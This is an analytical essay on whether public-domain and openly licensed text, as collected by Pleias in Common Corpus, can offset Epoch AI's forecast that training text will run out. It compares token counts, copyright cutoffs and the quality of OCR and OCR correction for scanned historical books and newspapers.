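# Pierre-Carl Langlais on the "data wall" and the scale of public-domain text

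## The forecast that training text will run out, and Langlais's answer

Pierre-Carl Langlais is a researcher in the digital humanities, which uses computers to study books, newspapers and other cultural records. He co-founded Pleias, a Paris start-up that trains language models on open data, meaning text that is in the public domain (not under copyright) or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. He also coordinates Common Corpus, the company's open collection of training text. His work is relevant to a dispute about the "data wall", the point at which developers of language models would have used all suitable human-written text and could not enlarge their training sets further.

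In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, averaging about 0.8 words in English. Most of the text comes from web crawls, in which programs automatically collect text from web pages. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens. *Data Commons*, a 2024 set of slides by Langlais and Stasenko, the two founders of Pleias, gives figures of 2 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and more than 15 trillion for Llama 3. Several models documented in 2025 used between 14 and 36 trillion, with Alibaba's Qwen 3 at the top of that range. The training set of a leading model had grown about a hundredfold in five years, far faster than the supply of human writing.

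### Epoch AI's forecast

The best-known forecast of when training text will run out comes from Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, and has two versions. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. They estimated the supply source by source. For books, they took 12 million titles in Amazon's Kindle store and 20 million in the Internet Archive, assumed 100,000 words per book, and averaged the result with a guess based on publishing rates, which gave 620 billion to 1.8 trillion words. They put scientific papers at a trillion words and public computer code at 320 billion to 4.2 trillion. They assumed that these three sources made up 30 to 50 per cent of a good training set and that the rest was filtered web pages and similar text, which gave a total of about 9 trillion words.

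Two years later, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) dropped this method in *Will we run out of data?* because of two findings. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text can train a better model than hand-picked collections of books and papers. There is far more web text, so this multiplied the estimate by five. Developers can also train a model on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the estimate again by two to five. The new estimate of the stock was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80 per cent interval), with a median of 2028.

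Villalobos and colleagues began the 2024 count by estimating the number of pages in Google's index. They measured how often words occur in a clean sample of web text, picked 100 words ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 300 million results, the index should hold about 300 billion pages. The 100 estimates varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 per cent interval from 100 to 1,200 billion. They then multiplied the number of pages by the average amount of plain text on a page in Common Crawl, a public web crawl, and adjusted the result for quality and for repeated passes over the same text. At the median page count, 300 trillion tokens is roughly 1,200 tokens a page, including repetition.

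To estimate when the stock of text would run out, they projected the growth of training sets. They made one projection from past growth and another from the computing power they expected developers to have, then combined the two. The second projection uses the rule of thumb that, for a fixed amount of computation, a model does best with about 20 tokens of text for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D tokens takes C = 6ND operations. With N = D/20 this becomes C = 0.3D², so four times the computation requires only twice the text. Setting D to 300 trillion gives about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Their fuller calculation gave 5 × 10²⁸, a level they expected developers to reach in 2028.

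Developers often ignore the rule, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 214 tokens per parameter, roughly eleven times the recommended ratio. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if everyone exceeded the ratio fivefold, but would run out by 2025 if everyone exceeded it a hundredfold.

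The 2024 estimate does not count scanned books, newspapers and PDF documents separately. It includes a scanned newspaper only if the text is on a page that Google indexes, and it counts a whole book at one web address as a single page of average length. Langlais's favourite sources are therefore largely missing. For books, though, the gap looks small. Epoch's upper figure for books in 2022 was 1.8 trillion words, or about 2.3 trillion tokens. Even with five passes through every book, that would add only about 11 trillion tokens to a stock of 300 trillion, under 4 per cent, and many of those books are still in copyright. Epoch was far less sure of other things, and doubt over how much of the web is in English could alone raise its total by a factor of 2.25. The gap for newspapers and administrative records can't be estimated in the same way, because neither version of the forecast has a figure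 for them.

### The forecast at the end of 2026

The first year of Epoch's forecast interval is nearly over. In May 2026 Epoch's page still gave its June 2024 figures. Qwen 3's training set of 36 trillion tokens equals 12 per cent of the estimated stock, and the human-written part of that set may be a good deal smaller. In *Training as we know it might end*, a 2025 post on his blog Vintage Data, Langlais guessed that a large share of it was synthetic data, meaning text written by a model, often from human-written sources. The leading American companies do not publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs.

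One such sign appeared in November 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it falls as models improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own curve, which also slopes downward.

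If a shortage of text were already holding back pretraining, we would expect such curves to flatten, but OpenAI's has steepened. This is decent evidence against a wall in 2026, but only for code, because OpenAI measured its loss on its own code. Code is one of the few fields in which Epoch already thought synthetic data reliable in 2024, since programs can be run to check whether they work. A model could keep improving at code while its developers ran short of good prose, and the curve would not show it. The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, wrote that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, neither the slow period nor the fast one has much to do with the supply of text.

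Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch thought developers would probably get past the bottleneck with synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images, and methods that learn more from less text. Developers could also enlarge the model without adding text. The researchers estimated that this would bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computation before progress levelled off.

### Scarcity and copyright

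The forecast is independent of the claim that nobody can train a good language model without copyrighted text, though people often conflate the two. Epoch counted text that the public can read, whether or not it was copyrighted, so its 300 trillion tokens include news articles that publishers own but post on open websites. Even if the web held enough text for decades, the lawful part of it could be too small to be useful. And a modest open collection might still be enough to train a good small model if the web's supply ran out next year.

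Training a competent model on open text alone would be enough to refute the copyright claim. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents an eight-terabyte open dataset, addresses whether this is possible but does not address scarcity. Refuting the scarcity claim would require either finding text that Epoch missed, in quantities that are significant relative to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or showing that developers can do without more text.

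Pleias has a financial interest in the copyright question. In the slides for a December 2025 talk, *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn* (Langlais, 2025), the company offers models to clients in regulated industries and warns them that whoever deploys a model is liable for what it reproduces. A customer who believes that has a reason to pay for a model with a clean copyright record. This interest doesn't make Langlais wrong, but it is a reason to prefer counts and test results to announcements.

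### Langlais's statements, 2024 to 2026

Langlais's first release on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, was a French public-domain corpus of 85 billion words, with 16 billion from books and 69 billion from newspapers and periodicals. He warned of frequent errors from optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts page images into text, and thought the best way to improve the corpus was to release it for free.

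The first version of Common Corpus followed in March 2024, with 500 billion words in several languages. In its announcement, *Releasing Common Corpus*, Pleias wrote that, contrary to "what most large AI companies claim", one can train a language model without copyrighted content. Pleias was answering the claim about copyright, but it also touched on quantity. It described the 500 billion words as only an initial part of what it had collected, and attributed the delay in releasing the rest partly to the slow work of checking when each copyright had expired.

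A month later Langlais spoke at a meeting organized by Open Future, a digital commons group. Open Future's *Common Corpus* (2024) reports that he argued that a model's abilities come from its training text, which makes the choice of text a cultural decision. He told the audience that "data issues are cultural issues". Scarcity was again not his subject. He also objected to the licensing deals that AI companies had begun to sign with publishers, such as OpenAI's with *Le Monde*. Only the largest firms can afford such deals, and he thought those firms would end up controlling access to the whole field.

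In slides prepared the same year, Langlais and Anastasia Stasenko pointed to Wikidata and similar databases of linked facts as a major open resource that nobody had used for pretraining. They also explained why developers neglect such sources. Developers have standard tools for removing duplicates and bad text from web crawls, but Pleias found no single method that worked for old newspapers, court records and scientific PDFs, and had to devise a separate treatment for each collection.

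By November 2024 Common Corpus had reached two trillion tokens. Pleias' *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024) again disputed the claim that training "requires copyrighted data". But Pleias conceded that Common Corpus, even combined with the other large open datasets, did not hold enough text for models much larger than a few billion parameters, which weakens any claim that such text is abundant. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, two trillion tokens would suffice for a model of 100 billion parameters. At the ratio Meta used for Llama 3, they would suffice for about nine billion, which is closer to Pleias' estimate. Pleias also acknowledged a shortage of creative writing, which users request from chatbots more than anything else and which is mostly under copyright.

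Langlais addressed scarcity directly in 2025. In the blog post on the end of training as we know it, he wrote that "there is no data shortage", basing the claim on synthetic data rather than library collections. If developers can generate good synthetic data without limit, he argued, only their computing resources constrain them. He added what he called a significant caveat, that the synthetic data has to be good, diverse and complex to begin with. Pleias tried the idea that November. *SYNTH* (2025) describes a dataset that the company generated mainly from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and two small models that it trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens of it. In the announcement, the company rates small, high-quality open sources above large collections of doubtful origin.

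Langlais used the phrase "data wall" once in his slides of December 2025, where he wrote that "beyond the concerns over the 'data wall'", web text seems to be reaching a limit in what models can learn from it. His example was models that cannot read a clock or a gauge because nearly all the online pictures of such instruments come from product descriptions. He also granted that good open datasets are too small, and recommended expanding them with synthetic data to make them usable. He does not argue in any of these texts that public-domain books and newspapers refute the forecast.

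He comes closest to that argument in *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the dataset, which appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *Common Corpus* uses the term "open data paradox" for the observation that major sources of open text are hard to find online and even rarer in training sets. If that is right, Epoch's method tends to miss these sources, since it starts from the pages that a search engine can find. How much that matters depends on the amount of text missed. Epoch calculated that about two quadrillion further tokens, from social media and private messages, would delay the bottleneck by a year and a half, and the dataset holds a thousandth of that amount.

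## Counts of open text: how much has been found

Common Corpus is one of the two largest collections of open text so far. Langlais and colleagues count 1.9986 trillion tokens in its 517 million documents, which they divide into six collections.

| Collection | Main contents | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | Old books, newspapers and periodicals | 886 | 44% |
| Government | Patents, laws, court decisions, financial reports | 407 | 20% |
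| Code | Openly licensed programs from GitHub | 283 | 14% |
| Science | Open-access papers and theses | 281 | 14% |
| Web | Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts | 73 | 4% |
| Wikidata | Database facts written out as text | 68 | 3% |

About 1.14 trillion tokens, or 57 per cent, are in the public domain. Half of the rest is under two permissive licences, Creative Commons Attribution for writing and the MIT licence for software, which require little more than crediting the author.

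A few large sources supply much of Common Corpus. The US Patent and Trademark Office accounts for 200.5 billion of the 407 billion government tokens. These come from a set of records from 2019 to 2022 that other researchers had already published. The Library of Congress's digitized American newspapers add 199 billion, and together the two sources make up a fifth of the corpus. Subsets containing only newspapers hold about 370 billion tokens, or 42 per cent of the culture collection. Another 269 billion are in subsets that mix newspapers with books, so newspapers may well supply more than half of the collection.

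The total has grown slowly. Pleias counted 2.003 trillion tokens in November 2024, slightly more than in the later paper. Between those two counts, the web collection shrank from 132 to 73 billion tokens and the culture collection from 927 to 886 billion, but Wikidata and more scientific papers offset most of the loss. In March 2026, Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* reported an update to 2.267 trillion, 13 per cent more than in November 2024, with new material from East Asia, India, Brazil and Africa.

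### Copyright cutoffs

Langlais and colleagues generally rely on established libraries to identify works that are out of copyright, and apply their own rules where they can't. For authors outside the United States, they wait until 70 years after the author's death, so they exclude a French novel from 1900 until 2031 if its author died in 1960. For American authors, they wait until 95 years after publication.

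The cutoff for newspapers and other works without an identifiable author is 1884. The rule allows for a contributor who lived 70 years after publication, then adds 70 years of protection, for a total of 140 years counted back from 2024. The appendix that sets out the rule mistakenly admits publications "after 1884". The notes on the Spanish, Dutch and several other collections describe keeping only titles published before 1884, which must be right because the calculation makes sense only that way.

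Such an early cutoff excludes a lot of text. The Polish subset of Common Corpus, which follows the 1884 rule, has 5.9 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of pre-1918 Polish with 3.1 billion words. Pleias measured 2.44 tokens per Polish word for its own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). At that rate, the corpus has about 7.5 billion tokens, even without the national library's newspapers. The later end date probably explains part of the difference.

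The cutoff does not apply to the biggest newspaper collections, because Pleias could rely on the libraries that hold them. The American papers run to 1963 and the German ones to 1957. Pleias also left out American works whose owners might have failed to renew their copyright, because it lacked the legal expertise to check them. Common Corpus's count of what the law allows is therefore cautious in some places and generous in others.

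### The open data paradox

The paper covers the paradox in only a few lines, but its remarks on individual collections and the experience of other dataset builders show how open text gets left out of training sets.

Libraries usually offer the text of their scans through search portals, bulk downloads or programming interfaces, which a crawler that follows links from page to page rarely reaches. Pleias had to gather its culture collection from library data dumps and, where no dump existed, one resource at a time.

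Access to some of these collections is also restricted. In the summer of 2026, Polona, the portal of the Polish National Library, required a login to download newspaper text, according to *Wieszcz-XIX*. By November it no longer did. HathiTrust, a digital library that American research libraries share, gives bulk access only to those who sign an agreement. Open Future (2025) noted in an outline for a European collection that many European libraries partly rely on Google to store the digital copies of their own books. Harvard also had to retrieve its scans from Google. Its team wrote software to request them, waited for Google to convert most of the volumes into a downloadable format, and needed at least 15 days for the transfer.

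Crawls also miss text because of file formats. On a scientific publisher's website, a typical crawl keeps the web page with the abstract but not the PDF with the full article. Langlais and colleagues sought out the PDFs. Wikidata has a similar problem because its bulk files store facts as codes. Pleias and Wikimedia Germany turned the entry "Q41309, P:27, Q171150" into "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary", and did the same for the rest of the database in about 300 languages.

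The last obstacle is identifying the licence. Even when a crawl captures open text, a developer often can't tell that it is open, because a Creative Commons logo on a blog may cover only one photograph. *The Common Pile v0.1* searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for such licence marks and got many false matches. It then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

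Langlais and colleagues tested the paradox on FineWeb, a large public training set made from Common Crawl. They checked its top 1,000 domains for overlap with Common Corpus and found it in less than 1 per cent of the domains and under 2 per cent of the pages.

This is good evidence that the two datasets draw on different websites. It is weaker evidence that they contain different text, because the paper describes comparing sites and pages, not wording. A Dickens novel or a court decision could have entered FineWeb from a site that Pleias never used. Some smaller sites outside the top 1,000 may also carry library material. The result can't be extended to companies that keep their training data secret. Microsoft and OpenAI gave money to Harvard's book project, so at least two big developers know about this kind of text.

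Parts of Common Corpus are not neglected. Wikipedia has long been a standard training source, the code comes from a public dataset called The Stack, and Pleias copied the Stack Exchange posts from The Pile, an older training set. Code and web text together make up 18 per cent of the corpus. The case for neglect is much stronger for old newspapers, library books and administrative PDFs, but it is weakening there too. By May 2025, according to the first version of the paper by Langlais and colleagues, seven European language models had trained on some or all of Common Corpus. One was the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's Salamandra, and its main French source was Pleias' collection of old French texts.

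### Independent counts

Harvard's collection gives the best check on the book counts. For *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) processed the 1,075,899 volumes that Google had listed for Harvard Library since 2006. They looked up each volume in HathiTrust's copyright database and released the 983,004 with usable text and no known copyright, which hold 242 billion tokens. The books are in the public domain, but the dataset came with a noncommercial licence and a form asking for contact details, so it does not meet Pleias' definition of open.

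The average Harvard volume has about 246,000 tokens, or nearly 200,000 words at the usual English ratio. That is twice the length Epoch assumed for a book in 2022. Even twice the most generous allowance for books, with five passes through each one, is less than 8 per cent of Epoch's later estimate for all text.

A developer who needs a specific kind of text will find much less in the collection. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a training set of English from 1700 to 1913, taken mostly from Harvard's books. After cleaning, the books supplied 53 billion tokens, a little over a fifth of the original 242 billion. A British Library collection added less than one billion.

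Token counts are also less exact than they look. Cargnelutti and colleagues ran the whole Harvard collection through the tokenizers of five language models and got between 248 and 311 billion tokens. Scanning errors probably inflate the counts, since a garbled word splits into more tokens. Pleias' tokenizer uses 1.33 tokens per word for clean English but about 1.5 for the Library of Congress newspapers, going by the paper's rounded figures.

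For government records, the independent count is far higher than Pleias'. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, estimated 1.35 trillion tokens in American, British and EU documents, extrapolating from a large sample. Of these, 975 billion are in company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Common Corpus took only the annual reports from that source and got 9.7 billion tokens, about a hundredth as many. This is the clearest sign that Common Corpus is incomplete. How much a model would gain from the other filings is less clear, because companies tend to repeat the same wording in them.

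Bommarito and colleagues accept a document only if it never had copyright, has lost it, or has a licence that imposes no serious burden. Wikipedia does not qualify because its licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms. The SEC filings, which make up almost three quarters of the dataset, qualify only on the third ground, because companies wrote them and the right to reuse them rests on securities law and the terms of the SEC's database. That ground is the least certain of the three, although the dataset was meant to avoid copyright risk.

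The same researchers claimed that Common Corpus contained a significant amount of copyrighted or restrictively licensed material, and that Pleias had not explained how it checked. The later paper does describe its rules. *The Common Pile v0.1* more specifically criticises Common Corpus for lacking full licence records for some documents and for relying on OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers whose licence data is known to contain errors. The Common Pile team left OpenAlex out for that reason, along with Pleias' YouTube transcripts. OpenAlex supplies 192 billion tokens to Common Corpus, so removing every paper that came through it would cut the total by just under a tenth. A share that size matters a great deal to a company worried about lawsuits, but removing it would hardly change the comparison with the web.

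The Common Pile draws on 30 sources, nearly all in English, and contains 7.6 terabytes of text, compared with 7.4 in Common Corpus. Langlais and colleagues report only one trillion tokens for the Common Pile. Their ratio of bytes to tokens would give about two trillion, so they were probably counting the text left after filtering.

These datasets overlap heavily, and three of them include patents and court decisions. If the overlap is ignored, the latest Common Corpus, KL3M, the Common Pile and Harvard's books total about 5.9 trillion tokens, which is an upper limit on what these projects have found.

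### Open text beside the web

Common Corpus's two trillion tokens are 0.7 per cent of Epoch's central estimate of 300 trillion, and 2 per cent of the bottom of its range. Epoch's estimate already allows for repeated passes over the same text. Five passes would bring Common Corpus to ten trillion tokens, or 3 per cent of the central estimate. The corpus is about one eighteenth the size of Qwen 3's 36-trillion-token training set, and the inflated total of 5.9 trillion is about a sixth.

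Langlais and colleagues reply that Common Corpus is far from covering all the open text available, and the SEC filings and Polish books support this. But they have never argued that the current stock is enough to train a large model. They acknowledge in the conference paper that Common Corpus alone can train only small models, which is consistent with what Pleias conceded in November 2024.

The counts are much stronger evidence that open text is underused than that there is a lot of it. Old newspapers, foreign-language books and official PDFs seem to be scarce in web-based training sets, but the text found so far is a small share of what the biggest developers consume. That share looks larger in some languages than in others. About three quarters of the 275 billion French tokens in Common Corpus come from old books and newspapers, and the corpus has more Latin than Italian.

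Text that libraries have scanned but not properly converted could add to the total. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) extracted 16.3 billion tokens from 1.47 million scans of public-domain newspapers at the Boston Public Library, or about 11,000 tokens a scan. They regard this as a first step towards processing tens of millions of scans. At the same yield, 50 million scans would give about 550 billion tokens. Cost is not much of an obstacle for a big developer. The team calculated that using leading commercial models on the Boston scans would have cost $250,000 to $800,000. It spent a fraction of that by running small models on its own machines. Even at the commercial price, a trillion tokens would cost $15 million to $50 million.

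The amount of text on unscanned paper is harder to estimate. In *Thomas Storrs on elastic data supply (from my email)*, a reader's message on the blog Marginal Revolution, Storrs wrote that the US National Archives hold 13.5 billion pieces of paper and had digitized 240 million, under 2 per cent. The archives aimed to reach 500 million by the end of 2026. If every sheet held as much text as a page in Harvard's books, about 630 tokens, the whole archive would hold 8.5 trillion tokens. The real figure is probably lower, and some of the papers are classified or otherwise restricted.

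Storrs adds that there are hundreds of billions more pages around the world. At the same number of tokens per page, 200 billion pages would hold 126 trillion tokens, over 40 per cent of Epoch's central estimate. But he gives no source for his page count, and someone would first have to scan the pages.

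## Measurements of scanning errors and attempts to repair them

Libraries ran most of their old books and newspapers through OCR years or decades ago, with software much weaker than today's. The culture collection of Common Corpus consists of such text, and its quality was one of the main complaints when the first version came out. A month later, in the announcement *Post-OCR-Correction* (2024), Pleias acknowledged that errors often occurred at least once every ten words. If Langlais is right that poor scanning limits the use of this text more than scarcity does, repairing it should be very useful.

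### How OCR fails on old print

OCR software has to find the blocks of text on a page, put them in order and recognize the letters line by line. Old print makes every step harder. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues, 2025) shows a passage from an 18th-century English book in which "picture" has become "pi&ure", apparently because a joined c and t looks like an ampersand. "General scope" has become "gneralfcope", because the long s of the period looks like an f. About 4 per cent of the characters in that passage are wrong, but a person can still read it. In another passage 19 per cent are wrong, and what was probably "broke up at six in the morning" reads "bke up at Sx in the Mo.r aig".

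Newspapers are also printed in columns, and software that reads straight across the page mixes lines from neighbouring articles. Correcting the spelling won't put those lines back in order. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of columns in Spanish works about the Visigoths. Many scanned PDFs carry a hidden layer of text from an earlier OCR run. When the team extracted this text, its character accuracy was 90 per cent on clean single-column scans but 57 per cent on pages with several columns. They also found words split in the middle, such as "aclama ción", and Roman numerals misread as digits, which turned King Liuva II into "Liuva 11".

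Some errors are hard to spot because they produce real words. Older OCR programs favour words that are common in modern text. According to Pleias, many 19th-century works in digital libraries contain the word "internet", usually a misreading of "interest".

None of this resembles the clutter of a web page, so Pleias treats each collection separately. Removing duplicates, a standard step with web crawls, was almost unnecessary. Langlais and colleagues found very few, they think because libraries avoid digitizing the same work twice.

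In April 2024 Pleias acted on Langlais's belief that the best way to improve flawed text is to release it. The company published a billion words of machine-corrected text, about 0.2 per cent of the corpus at the time, so that outsiders could judge the corrections, but advised against using the text directly. There is some precedent for relying on outsiders, since volunteers have corrected newspaper articles on Trove, the Australian national library's website. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, checked such corrections and used them as reference text for training correction models. That set has only 208 articles, so it does not show that volunteers could correct billions of words.

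### The Pleias tools

OCRoscope estimates how damaged a text is without a correct copy to compare it with. It first runs a language detector on the whole document, which usually identifies the language even in poor text because enough words survive. It then runs the detector on every overlapping sequence of seven words (a 7-gram). A few errors in a string that short make the detector assign it to another language or to none. The quality score is the share of 7-grams that still match the document's language. Pleias chose an old detector, cld2, over its more accurate successor because its results are more sensitive to errors.

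Langlais and colleagues demonstrate OCRoscope on the *Mercure Français* of 25 January 1793. In the OCR text, the Swedish duke-regent appears as "Uc-régeik", and what was probably "le patriote Thorild" appears as "n k M p v riote Thorild". OCRoscope failed to recognize 41 per cent of the 7-grams, which gives a score of 59 per cent. The French National Library's figure for the document was 85 per cent.

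The library didn't necessarily overstate the quality of its scans, because the two figures measure different things. The library estimated the share of valid words, while OCRoscope counts strings of seven words, and a single bad word lies in seven of them. If 85 per cent of the words were valid and errors fell independently, 32 per cent of the 7-grams (0.85⁷) would be free of errors, 68 per cent would contain at least one bad word, and 28 per cent would contain two or more. OCRoscope's 41 per cent lies between those last two values, so both figures could well be right. This is only one document, picked as an illustration, and it can't represent the whole culture collection.

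OCRerrcr, whose name imitates a scanning error, marks individual errors, such as "irom" for "from". Pleias trained it on about 1,000 documents with hand-labelled errors. It is more accurate than OCRoscope, especially where errors are few, but slower on a very large corpus. When OCR has reduced a page to a string of characters, Segmentext labels the headings, tables, references, page headers and running text. It was trained on 3,500 annotated documents.

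OCRonos repairs scanning errors. Pleias made it by further training Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, on damaged text from its own collections. In one example, it turns "Theguaran tees offered cover death,disability" back into normal English. Langlais and colleagues write that it is generally faithful and rarely changes a correct word, though it sometimes repeats one. They add that on badly damaged pages it can act as "a synthetic rewriting tool rather than a strict correction tool".

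A rewriter of this kind fills in what a text probably said. Pleias' 2024 announcement shows the risk with an 1890 article from the *Omaha Bee*. The OCR text gives the time of a fire as "2M : this morning". The corrected version gives it as 2:30, which Pleias noted might be wrong. The correction also changes "Special Tele-pram" to "Special Telegraph", though the paper must have printed "Special Telegram", and drops a garbled word before "estimated" that was probably "roughly". A reader without the scan would take the result for a clean transcription.

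In a worse case, a model correcting an English newspaper article from 1853 rewrote it in French and changed a volume of more than four hundred pages into one of four and a half hours. Pleias trained OCRonos to avoid switching languages in this way.

For training a language model, a plausible guess may well be better than gibberish. But heavily repaired text is partly synthetic, so it should not count in full as newly found human writing. Langlais and colleagues also suggest that leftover errors might teach models to handle typing mistakes.

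### Independent tests of correction

Other researchers have tried the same approach with different models, and their results range from excellent to harmful. They mostly report the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct text.

Kanerva and colleagues asked seven models to correct old text. One was the chat version of Llama 3 8B, without the extra training that Pleias gave OCRonos. On average, it cut the error rate by 7 per cent in 18th-century English but raised it by 69 per cent in old Finnish newspapers. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, cutting the error rate by 58 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Finnish. The researchers did not count modernized letters, such as an s for a long s, as errors. If they had, GPT-4o would have cut the error rate by only 35 per cent in English and raised it in Finnish.

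Gómez Rey and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3 8B to correct the output of five text-extraction methods, and overall accuracy fell every time. With the common OCR program Tesseract, it dropped from 89.1 to 78.8 per cent. Accuracy fell even for PDFs that had never been on paper and so had no scanning errors to fix. Some of the damage may have come from remarks that the model added around the text. Kanerva and colleagues removed such remarks automatically, and without that step Llama 3 8B would have raised the English error rate by 74 per cent instead of lowering it.

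The best results come from the contest Ehrmann and colleagues organized in 2026. Four teams corrected English, French and German print from the 17th to the 20th century without seeing the page images. The winning system cut the error rate from 2.26 to 0.50 per cent. It came from the French National Library and the French company Mistral, which had further trained a 24-billion-parameter model on about 80 billion tokens of the library's pre-1900 documents, along with other text. So at least one commercial developer now trains on the kind of material Langlais calls neglected. The weakest French entry, an 8-billion-parameter model with no special training, made the text slightly worse.

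Model size and specialized training seem to explain most of the disagreement. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports a similar difference on historical newspapers, where larger models corrected the text faithfully and smaller ones tended to add text.

OCRonos is a small, specially trained model. The most similar entry in the contest, from the University of La Rochelle, was a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the contest's own examples, and it cut errors by 22 per cent. This suggests that OCRonos brings a useful but modest gain, although the two models were trained on different material. The contest's starting error rate is close to the one Pleias described for Common Corpus, where one bad word in ten comes to 2 per cent of characters if words average five letters and each bad word has one wrong letter. But the organizers left out documents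 with error rates above 15 per cent, so the results don't cover the pages on which OCRonos's output is guesswork.

### Filtering historical prejudice

A perfect transcription of an old newspaper may still contain text that a developer doesn't want a model to imitate. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), including Langlais, tried a filter designed for modern web text and found it unsuitable. It treated capital letters and words such as "army" and "fear" as signs of toxicity. A standard list of banned words would have removed newspaper items that used "bitch" to mean a female dog.

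They therefore trained their own classifier, Celadon. It scores a text from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A 3 means that the text openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. People annotated only 15 passages, which the researchers used to choose a model, Llama 3.1, and refine its instructions. Llama 3.1 then annotated two million more passages, and the researchers trained Celadon on about 640,000 of those. On passages held back for testing, Celadon's accuracy was 70 to 75 per cent, depending on the category, weighted so that the many harmless texts did not dominate the result. This accuracy is agreement with Llama 3.1's annotations, so it does not measure how often people would agree with Celadon.

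A text with a total score of 3 or less passes unchanged, unless all 3 points come from one category. In that case, and for totals of 4 to 6, Llama 3.1 writes a content warning. For totals of 7 or more, it rewrites the text to remove the prejudice. This rule is lenient because no category can exceed 3, so a total of 7 requires points in at least three categories. An article calling for racial violence could score 3 for race and 3 for violence and still keep its original wording.

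Arnett and colleagues were lenient on purpose. They feared losing the historical context, and they had less text to spare than developers who filter the web, because digitized historical text is "much more sparse". Their paper, which Langlais co-authored, thus treats public-domain text as scarce compared with the web.

The filter removes little text. Outside the violence category, generally fewer than 5 per cent of texts scored above zero. The larger problems are that some prejudice remains and that, in the worst texts, a model's version replaces the historical source.

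### Rereading the page images

The alternative to correcting old text is to run new OCR software on the page images. A post quoted on the blog Ftrain attributes the latest generation of this software to AI companies "running out of tokens" and looking for new sources. That is one commentator's view, but if it is right, some developers took the data wall seriously and looked for more text where Langlais had recommended.

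Majstorovic and van Strien compared 14 open OCR models in *FineBooks*, which announced a 2026 project by Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI. Majstorovic had earlier compiled some of the books and newspapers in Common Corpus. The test used 2,165 pages from six natural-history volumes of the 18th and 19th centuries, in English, French, German and Latin. Experts had transcribed these pages for a European project. The best model, dots.mocr, reached a character accuracy of 97.6 per cent. Running the leading models cost between a few cents and a few dollars per thousand pages.

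Several models came close to dots.mocr, and with only six books the differences between them may be due to chance. FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard* reports that some models add text to nearly empty pages and others get stuck repeating the same text, so new software can also produce words that aren't in the original.

At a character accuracy of 97.6 per cent, 11 per cent of five-letter words would contain an error if errors were independent (1 − 0.976⁵). Real errors tend to cluster, so they affect fewer words. In the English books that Kanerva and colleagues used, 7 per cent of characters and 22 per cent of words were wrong, where the same calculation predicts 30 per cent of words. With the most accurate software that Gómez Rey and colleagues tested, 1.3 per cent of characters and 2.3 per cent of words were wrong. Applying the ratios of word errors to character errors from these two studies,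 97.6 per cent accuracy would mean errors in about 4 to 8 per cent of words.

We also cannot expect 97.6 per cent everywhere, because the FineBooks test had no newspapers and no Fraktur, the blackletter type of most old German print. *Churro* (2025) presents a model that scored 82.3 per cent on the printed pages of a more varied historical collection, and no other model tested did better. The two scores are not directly comparable because the pages and models differ, but the gap is a reason not to apply the higher score to all old print.

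FineBooks measured how well software transcribes a page. It did not measure how much old OCR harms a language model, which would require training two models on the same books, one on the old text and one on a better transcription.

The case for rereading is strongest where the old software lost the layout. On pages with several columns, Gómez Rey and colleagues got 98.1 per cent accuracy from Marker, a program that analyses the layout and reads the text from the image. Correcting the text from the other programs never gave more than 79 per cent. Cutting pages into pieces first does not always work, and their three attempts scored between 9 and 52 per cent overall. But it can work at scale. Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released* reports that Harvard's team cut 1.47 million newspaper scans into 83 million pieces, or about 56 a scan.

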